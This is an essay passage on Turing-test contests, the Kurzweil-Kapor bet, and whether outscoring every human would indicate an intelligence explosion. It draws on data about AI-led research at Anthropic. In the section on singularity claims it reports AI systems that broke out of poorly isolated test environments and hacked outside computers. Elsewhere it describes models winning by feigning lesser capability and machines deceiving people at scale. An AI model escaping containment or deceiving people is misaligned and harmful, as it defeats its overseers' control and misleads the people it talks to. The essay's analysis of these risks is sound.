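| Human players, on average | 40% |
| ICE-CIG2012 | 36.0% |
| NeuroBot | 26.1% |
| GladiatorBot | 21.7% |
| AMISBot | 16.0% |

A player's humanness rating is how often it was judged human, and the average person's rating fell below the organisers' pass mark. The players were also poor judges. The six bots averaged 34%, only six points below the people, and at those rates a judge who met equal numbers of each would be right about 53% of the time.

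The winning margin was very thin. Players judged UT² human in 14 of 27 verdicts and MirrorBot in 12 of 23. One changed tag, from "human" to "bot", would have dropped either winner to 48% and lost it the grand prize. The 95% interval for UT² runs from about 34% to 69%, which includes the human average. The result is good evidence that the two bots were in the same range as people, but weak evidence that they were judged human more often.

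The bots certainly hadn't beaten everyone. UT Austin announced that the judges found UT² more human-like than half of the people it played against. If that is literally true, the other half scored at least as well as the bot's 52%. Since the average for all the people was 40%, the remaining half must then have averaged 28% or less (counting each person equally). People's scores apparently varied widely, and the bots beat the average because it was pulled down by people whom other players usually took for bots.

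Inexperience and the instructions given to players can explain why some people did so badly. *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* (2021), a review of such contests, recommends training beginners before they take part, because other players can easily mistake a novice for a weak bot. In the first two BotPrize contests, the organisers told the human players to play as they normally would, and a person absorbed in a shooting match has little reason to do things that only a human would do.

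The judging gun may have distorted the results too. When the organisers introduced it in 2010, judging became part of the fight, because a correct tag killed the target and a wrong one killed the player who fired it. Critics complained that this changed how people played, and *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* lists Polceanu, a winner of the grand prize, among them. Under the earlier, much stricter rules, a candidate, human or bot, passed only if four out of five judges gave it the top rating for humanness.

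In a shooting game, unlike a conversation, it is obvious what being better than people would involve, and the designers of UT² deliberately avoided it. They used an evolutionary algorithm to train the bot's fighting, rewarding versions that dealt more damage, took less and bumped into fewer walls. They then made its aim worse when it moved quickly or its target was far away, so that it wouldn't develop a perfect shot. When the bot got stuck, it replayed movements they had recorded from real players, and it pretended to play the judging game. MirrorBot took imitation further, and in *MirrorBot*, Polceanu credits its score partly to copying other players' behaviour.

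With perfect aim, UT² would have won more fights, but players would probably have tagged it as a bot more often. *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* also reviews work by another group of researchers, who assumed that a believable bot in the same game should get a middling score. In their experiment, the bot that seemed most believable had the lowest score.

### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

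In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and they had to decide what passing meant. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules, which are far more demanding than those of any test a machine has passed so far. A committee of three, with one member chosen by each side and a neutral third member, picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. The foils must be biological humans without any machine or genetic enhancement. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text message for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews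 per trial. The foils are told to seem as human as they can, and both they and the computer may make up a life story.

The computer then has to pass in two ways:

- **Human determination.** Each judge says whether each of the four participants is human or machine. At least two of the three judges must call the computer human.
- **Rank order.** Each judge ranks the four participants from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two or more of the foils.

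The rank-order rule comes close to the idea of outperforming people, but it asks for much less than beating all of them. Suppose the judges give these ranks:

| Participant | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Foil A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The computer passes this part because its median of 3 is higher than those of foils B and C, even though foil A finished above it and the third judge thought it the least human of the four. If the first two judges also called it human, it has passed both parts. Ties also count in its favour. The rule requires the computer to be roughly as convincing as a typical person, which fits the bet's purpose, since Kurzweil says a machine that passes has demonstrated human-level intelligence, not anything above it.

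Even a perfect imitation could fail. If judges called each participant human 67% of the time, as they did with real people in Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, and decided independently, at least two of the three judges would call a perfect imitation human in only 75% of trials. It would pass the rank-order part at least half the time, but by no means always. The committee has to run at least three trials in each session, but the general rules leave open how many the computer must pass, and that number could decide the bet.

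Requiring the computer to finish above all three foils would turn the rank-order rule into a test of beating everyone, but three people are too few to make it a strong test. Even if the judges rank everyone perfectly, a machine more convincing than 80% of humanity has a 0.8³ = 51% chance of finishing above three people picked at random, although more than a billion people are more convincing than it is.

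The bet is still open. Its page named no winner as of April 2026. Anyone on the committee can call for a session before the final one in 2029 if they raise the money, but short games run by university researchers don't count. In July 2025, four months after the preprint on GPT-4.5 appeared, forecasters on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60% chance. (Manifold is a prediction market where users trade on the answers to questions. This one depends on the Long Now Foundation's announcement and not on what the traders think of the machines.)

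When news spread in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil talked to it, published the transcript and judged it inadequate, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed. He deserves credit for rejecting this one, since accepting it would have suited his side of the bet. His response also shows the advantage of writing down the rules before anyone knows the result. The milestone of outperforming every human has no such rules, so its supporters could announce it after any sufficiently impressive score.

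### Measuring ability beyond the human range

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate intelligence in machines and animals, discusses the general problem in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020). An imitation test uses people as the reference. While a machine performs worse than people, the gap shows roughly how far it has to go, but once it matches them, the comparison can't measure further progress. Hernández-Orallo writes of an "abyss" beyond superhuman performance. He also describes how AI researchers deal with the same problem in other tests, by replacing each benchmark with a harder one as soon as machines reach human level on it.

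If machines get every question right on most benchmarks, someone can write harder questions, and a machine that answers them has shown more ability. The Turing test can't be extended this way, because a machine has to hide whatever it does better than people. Harder questions from the judge wouldn't help, because past a certain point a person would answer "I don't know", and any machine can give that answer.

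Hernández-Orallo argues that machines should eventually replace people both as the thing to be imitated and as the judge. Other machines would then provide reference points beyond the human range. This seems right for measuring ability, and chess has worked this way for years. Programmers rate the best chess engines by having them play each other, because the engines beat people so consistently that those games no longer show which engine is better. An engine can therefore show that it has improved, and its rating can keep rising, without a human opponent.

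A judge could easily run a Turing test between two machines by talking to both and picking the one that seemed more human. Enough of these games would produce a ranking that went well past the best person. But the judge would still be comparing each machine with an idea of a human being, so the top machine would be the one that best fitted that idea. Using an automated judge wouldn't solve this either, as GPTZero's preference for ELIZA shows. To measure superhuman ability, the examiner has to give machines a task that gets harder without limit and let them do it as well as they can.

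## Would the milestone tell us anything about a singularity?

Forecasts of a singularity also involve a machine that beats every human, but at intellectual work in general. Whether the milestone would show that such a machine had arrived or was close depends on what abilities the forecasters had in mind and how closely a Turing test score is related to those abilities.

### What the forecasters predicted

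The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

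The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the word "singularity" popular. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress so much that we would have to discard our existing models of the world. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it we would only get "a glut of technical riches". He thought it could come from a machine that thinks by itself, but also from people working closely with computers or from biological improvements to the human brain. Neither of the last two could enter a Turing test as a machine.

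Even Ray Kurzweil, the test's best-known champion, leaves sixteen years between a pass and the singularity. He expects a machine to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted the singularity for 2045. In his view, a pass shows that a machine has reached human-level intelligence, and the singularity requires much further growth.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turns Good's reasoning into a formal argument. He distinguishes three levels: AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack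 of interest in going further, or a deliberate effort to stop.

The second step depends on whether the method that produces AI can be extended. Prinz (2013), a critic of the argument, summarises the step as the claim that the method we use to reach human level should also let us build something above it. That is more plausible for some methods than others. Engineers who copied a brain neuron by neuron without understanding it might not know how to improve the copy.

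After hearing Chalmers give the argument as a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a piece for IEET, a technology ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but the definitions assume that we can place people and machines on a single scale of intelligence, an assumption Chalmers admits someone might reject. Anyone who treats the milestone as the arrival of AI+ must also assume that the Turing test score is that scale.

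Chalmers measures intelligence by what a system does, which lets him set aside the objections of Searle and Block. If a machine designs better AI systems, they are better whether or not it understands anything, so its possible lack of a mind isn't the problem with linking the milestone to a singularity.

### From a test score to an explosion

To get from the milestone to a singularity, a supporter needs three premises:

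1. A machine that outscores every human on the Turing test has general intellectual ability above the human range.
2. That ability includes designing AI systems better than people can.
3. Better AI systems will design better ones still, so progress will feed on itself.

Good needed only the third premise, because the other two follow from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that is better than people at all intellectual work, including designing machines. The milestone's supporters must establish the first premise before they can use his argument.

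The converse of the first premise is much more plausible, and the two are easy to confuse. A machine that surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity would also surpass everyone at impersonating people, and could presumably reach the milestone with ordinary judges if it tried. But a machine can be the best at impersonating people without being the best at anything else, just as chess programs have beaten every human at chess for about twenty years without setting off an intelligence explosion.

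A supporter can answer that conversation covers far more than chess. Turing wrote that questions and answers were suitable for almost any field of human endeavour. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people for decades regarded passing the test as nearly impossible and as a strong indicator of general intelligence. But judges usually make small talk, even though they may ask about any field.

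The way GPT-4.5 outscored its human opponents is the clearest evidence against the first premise. The persona prompt doubled the model's win rate without improving its knowledge or reasoning, and if anything, the model won by acting less capable than it was.

The score doesn't reliably rise with ability either. GPT-5, a newer and generally more capable model, scored lower with the same persona. Its longer games may explain the difference, but either way the lower score isn't a sign that GPT-5 is worse at mathematics or programming.

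Vinge gives an older example of a top score that shows very little. He remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. If he was right, a person using a computer could already score above the human range on a test meant to measure intelligence, and no runaway process followed.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals efficiently in many domains. Their definition doesn't include similarity to humans. Leaving it out seems right for this purpose, because an AI system that invents a better training method contributes to an explosion whether or not it can pass as human in conversation.

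AI researchers don't seem to have treated reported passes of the Turing test as important events. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, observes that these reports have had relatively little effect, although nearly every AI textbook discusses the test. He wrote before GPT-4.5's result, when the reported passes were weaker.

### Korb's genuine test

The best defence of a link between the Turing test and a singularity comes from the AI researcher Kevin Korb, who thought that passing a "genuine" Turing test would be enough to launch the singularity. He thought this even though he agreed with Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that human-like intelligence has to engage with the real world, which the test doesn't check. He also thought very little of the tests machines had passed. In 2014, after the news about Eugene Goostman, he wrote in The Conversation that programs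 fool people more easily when they imitate someone whose knowledge or range of behaviour is limited.

Korb thought it very unlikely that anyone would emulate a human brain in software by 2029, and considered 500 years a more reasonable estimate. He admitted that in Turing's time he might have said the same about something like the Internet. Language models have since taken a route that doesn't involve emulating a brain.

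He doesn't say in detail what makes a test genuine, so we have to supply the details. Suppose the test lasts a month, and both the judges and the human witnesses are experienced AI researchers. The judges can set any task that someone can do at a computer, such as finding out why a training run failed, or designing an experiment, running it and defending the results. If the judges can't tell the machine from the human witnesses, it has done a month of AI research about as well as the witnesses have.

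That would be a very important result. The developers could run thousands of copies of the machine day and night, which might speed up AI research enormously even if no copy were more intelligent than the best human researcher. Korb's claim is plausible on this version of the test, though it still depends on the third premise.

But a machine passes this test by matching people, and outscoring them wouldn't be further evidence of research ability. If one machine won 50% of its games and another won 70%, the second wouldn't necessarily be the better researcher. It might just sound more human in casual conversation.

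The disguise is also unnecessary, since the evidence comes entirely from the research tasks. An examiner could set the same tasks openly and grade the results. This would be a better test, because a machine that could finish the month's work in an afternoon wouldn't have to hide its speed.

### What AI already does in AI research

We no longer need to guess from conversation whether machines can help design AI. Turing test scores can't show how much AI systems are speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show this either, and that it takes direct evidence from inside AI companies.

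In September 2026, Anthropic published such evidence about Claude, its family of language models. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). More than 90% of the work was at least AL3, at which the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Claude didn't reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

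*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other internal documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

So the company used its own product to grade that product's work, and outsiders can't check the tasks. Even if the 26% is accurate, it measures who does the work, not how much faster the work gets done. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. That is fair, but the figures don't show how large the speedup is.

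Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why the difference is important. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the time and now takes none. The whole job would then be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If AI made 90% of the work ten times as fast, the job would be about 5.3 times as fast, and the remaining 10% would take up more than half of the time. Human review of code has become this kind of bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

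Other estimates of the speed-up vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The figure in Anthropic's system card (a published safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview was about four times. Both figures are self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues find such numbers hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear.

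AI systems are also much better at some parts of AI research than others. In recent system cards, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but did badly on complex debugging. This is a problem for the second premise, because even ability at AI research isn't a single thing that a machine either has or lacks.

Between February and August 2026, the share of work that Claude led at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. None of the three-party Turing test studies published in those months tested whether a machine could beat every human, so anyone waiting for that milestone would have had no warning of the change. AI can evidently take over a good deal of AI research without anyone having shown that it has reached the milestone.

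### Does the process feed on itself?

The third premise doesn't depend on the Turing test, but the milestone's supporters need it as much as Good did. Chalmers quotes a simple version by Eliezer Yudkowsky from 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and that the designers are AI systems running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The designers are then twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

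2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and after four years the speed would be infinite, if physics allowed it.

This assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. If the easy improvements come first, later doublings will take more work. The table shows how many years each doubling takes under different assumptions.

| Work needed for each doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
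| Same as for the last one | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Twice as much | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Three times as much | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

In all three cases machines design better machines, as Good imagined, but only the first leads to an explosion. In the third, progress slows even though the designers keep getting faster. So Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism and add that progress may also stall for lack of something AI can't supply, such as chips for experiments, good data or human judgement.

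They then try to estimate which case we are in. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and other outside inputs stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- **The return to research**, or how much better algorithms get when research effort increases. Algorithms count as better if they need less computing power to reach the same capability. By one estimate their efficiency has tripled each year, while research inputs have also roughly tripled, so this number is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.
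- **The effect of better AI on research.** This is the least certain of the three.
- **The effect of better algorithms on AI capability.** The researchers put this at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

The second number must therefore be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a one-point rise on the capabilities index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

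At 9%, the product is about 0.6. If researchers make algorithms 10% more efficient, the improved AI helps them gain roughly another 6%, then about 3.5%, then 2%, until the effect dies out. These extra gains add up to about 14%, more than the original 10%, but progress would still stop without new outside inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues call this calibration very rough, and changing one input can reverse the conclusion. They also cite an estimate that algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year when all stages of training are counted. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the return to research would be ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research inputs may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported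 in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The calculation also leaves out a slower loop in which better AI earns more money, which is spent on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut the computing power for that process to zero, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would look explosive until the other process accounted for nearly all the computing power used.

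Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, because programs can easily check whether an algorithm runs faster, whereas it is harder to check whether a legal strategy or a business plan is good. The early part of an intelligence explosion might therefore have no effect on how well machines hold a conversation.

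Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In the first, progress levels off, perhaps for lack of energy or chips. In the second, AI makes research far more efficient while people still decide its direction. In the third, AI improves itself without people. Anthropic believes it is on the second path and considers the first unlikely because it sees no sign of progress flattening. The absence of such a sign is weak evidence, since growth can look exponential until shortly before it levels off.

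### Claims that the singularity is already here

Some executives say the singularity has already arrived. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports their claims from 2026, along with a milder one by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who suggests that we are in its early stages. Musk based his claim on AI systems that had hacked into outside computer systems and solved open mathematical problems, rather than on the Turing test.

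Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, replied that the hacking was due to the companies' incompetence in not properly isolating the systems they were testing. This explains how the systems got out, but explains less about what they could do once they had. Crowcroft also said that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint. He accepts that AI will eventually do most of the work of improving AI but says this is arriving slowly, which is wrong if Anthropic's figures are even roughly right.

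Gary Marcus called the claim that we have passed the singularity "laughable". He argued that the word usually means a step beyond machines that can do anything a human expert can, and that current systems haven't reached even that level. The neuroscientist Anil Seth also pointed to their uneven abilities, and said that a singularity has to "be good at everything and change everything". That reasonably describes a completed singularity. But an intelligence explosion could start with a machine that was good at AI research and mediocre at much else, so weaknesses in other areas don't rule out that one has begun.

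Seth's best argument is that from any point on an exponential curve, the part ahead looks impossibly steep and the part behind looks flat, so the feeling that we have reached a turning point is no evidence that we have. He concludes that we will only be able to recognise the singularity in hindsight.

The first part of that argument is right, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Exponential growth has a constant rate, such as 50% a year, while in a self-sustaining acceleration the rate rises even when outside inputs stay fixed. Researchers could measure that difference while it is happening, but only with much better data than AI companies now publish.

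The hacking incidents were real failures of control, and a loss of control is one mark of a singularity. But Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after one of them. A company that can stop training its models hasn't lost control of technological change in that sense, and people can still supply what Chalmers calls a defeater.

### What makes a threshold useful

If people want a named event to watch for, it should be observable, hard for a developer to fake, closely tied to the process they are worried about, and early enough to serve as a warning. The last condition may be difficult to meet, because Vinge expected the event that triggers the singularity to surprise even the researchers involved.

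The milestone does badly on all of this. Showing that a machine has beaten everyone would take thousands of games against specially chosen opponents. A developer can raise the score by giving the machine a better persona, and an organiser can raise it by choosing easier judges. The milestone also has almost no connection to AI research.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a more general threshold. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as people can.) The paper rates AI systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform, from "Competent", which is at least as good as the median, up to "Superhuman", which outperforms 100% of humans. It rates narrow systems, which do one kind of task, separately from general ones. A machine that reached the milestone would be a Superhuman narrow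 system, like a chess program.

The general Superhuman level is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine and much more relevant to a singularity. AI research would be one of the tasks, and a machine couldn't reach the level with a single trick. But the paper doesn't fix a list of tasks, so nobody could say exactly when a machine had reached it. The level would also come too late to be a warning if AI research accelerated first. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* notes that a machine only as intelligent as an unremarkable person could count as AGI without being superintelligent. Enough copies of a machine well below the Superhuman level might be able to start an intelligence explosion.

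Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "modern Turing test" in 2023. The machine receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months, with very little human help. It would have to find a product, negotiate with a manufacturer and run the marketing. Anyone can check the result by looking at the bank balance, and the task requires planning and action, which a five-minute chat doesn't.

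A developer could game Suleyman's test. Suppose a mediocre machine has a 1% chance of making the million through luck. A developer who runs 300 copies has a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, and can publicise only that one. The machine could also cheat its customers. To rule out both, the organiser would have to count every attempt and check how the machine made the money. The test is somewhat relevant to a singularity, because profits can pay for more chips, but a machine could be excellent at running a business and have no skill at training AI.

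Marcus and Miles Brundage, who runs an institute that verifies claims about AI, listed ten tasks that a machine should do as well as the best human experts before it counts as AGI. They include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. A list is harder to game than a single task. However, Nobel committees often take decades to recognise a discovery, and writing an excellent screenplay is not evidence that AI can improve itself.

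| Threshold | Can outsiders observe it? | Is it hard to game? | Is it tied to AI improving AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outscoring every human on the Turing test | With great effort | No | Hardly at all |
| DeepMind's general "Superhuman" level | Only once someone fixes the tasks | Yes, if the tasks are varied and new | Yes, but it may come too late |
| Suleyman's money-making test | Yes | Only if every attempt counts | Slightly, through money for chips |
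| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | For some of the tasks | Fairly | Only through scientific research |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Not without company data | Not if companies supply the data unchecked | Yes, directly |

For someone worried about an intelligence explosion, the last row is the best one to watch, although it is currently the hardest to observe. Cunningham and colleagues list information companies could publish to make observing it easier, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic has announced it will bring in independent evaluators, who could check figures like its 26% if they get access to the underlying tasks.

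### Where the milestone would be useful

The milestone is more useful as a sign of how easily machines could deceive people. The test's dependence on human judges is an advantage here, because a fraudster's victims are also human. If a machine could outscore trained actors and con artists with many kinds of judge, experience with human impostors would no longer prepare anyone to detect the machine. A bank that relied on its staff to notice when a customer didn't sound right would need another way to check who was writing.

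But trust online would suffer long before any machine beat everyone. In Jones and Bergen's experiment with students, judges called GPT-4o human 77% of the time and real people human 71% of the time. Suppose you meet a stranger online who is equally likely to be a person or a machine like that, and the stranger seems human to you. The chance that the stranger is a person is then 71 ÷ (71 + 77), or about 48%, so your impression is almost no help in telling which it is and makes a person slightly less likely.

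A machine can also do more harm than a more convincing human impostor by talking to more people. In a hypothetical example, a fraudster who has 20 conversations a day and fools one person in four would deceive 5 people a day. A machine that fools one in a hundred but has 10,000 conversations a day would deceive 100. Raising its success rate to 2% would double that number, though the machine would still be much less convincing than the fraudster.

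A better measure for this purpose would be how often current machines fool ordinary people, compared with how often those people recognise each other as human, with the test repeated regularly using new judges. As Seth says, what it takes to convince us keeps changing, so even a win over every human would soon be an outdated guide to what the newest machines can do.
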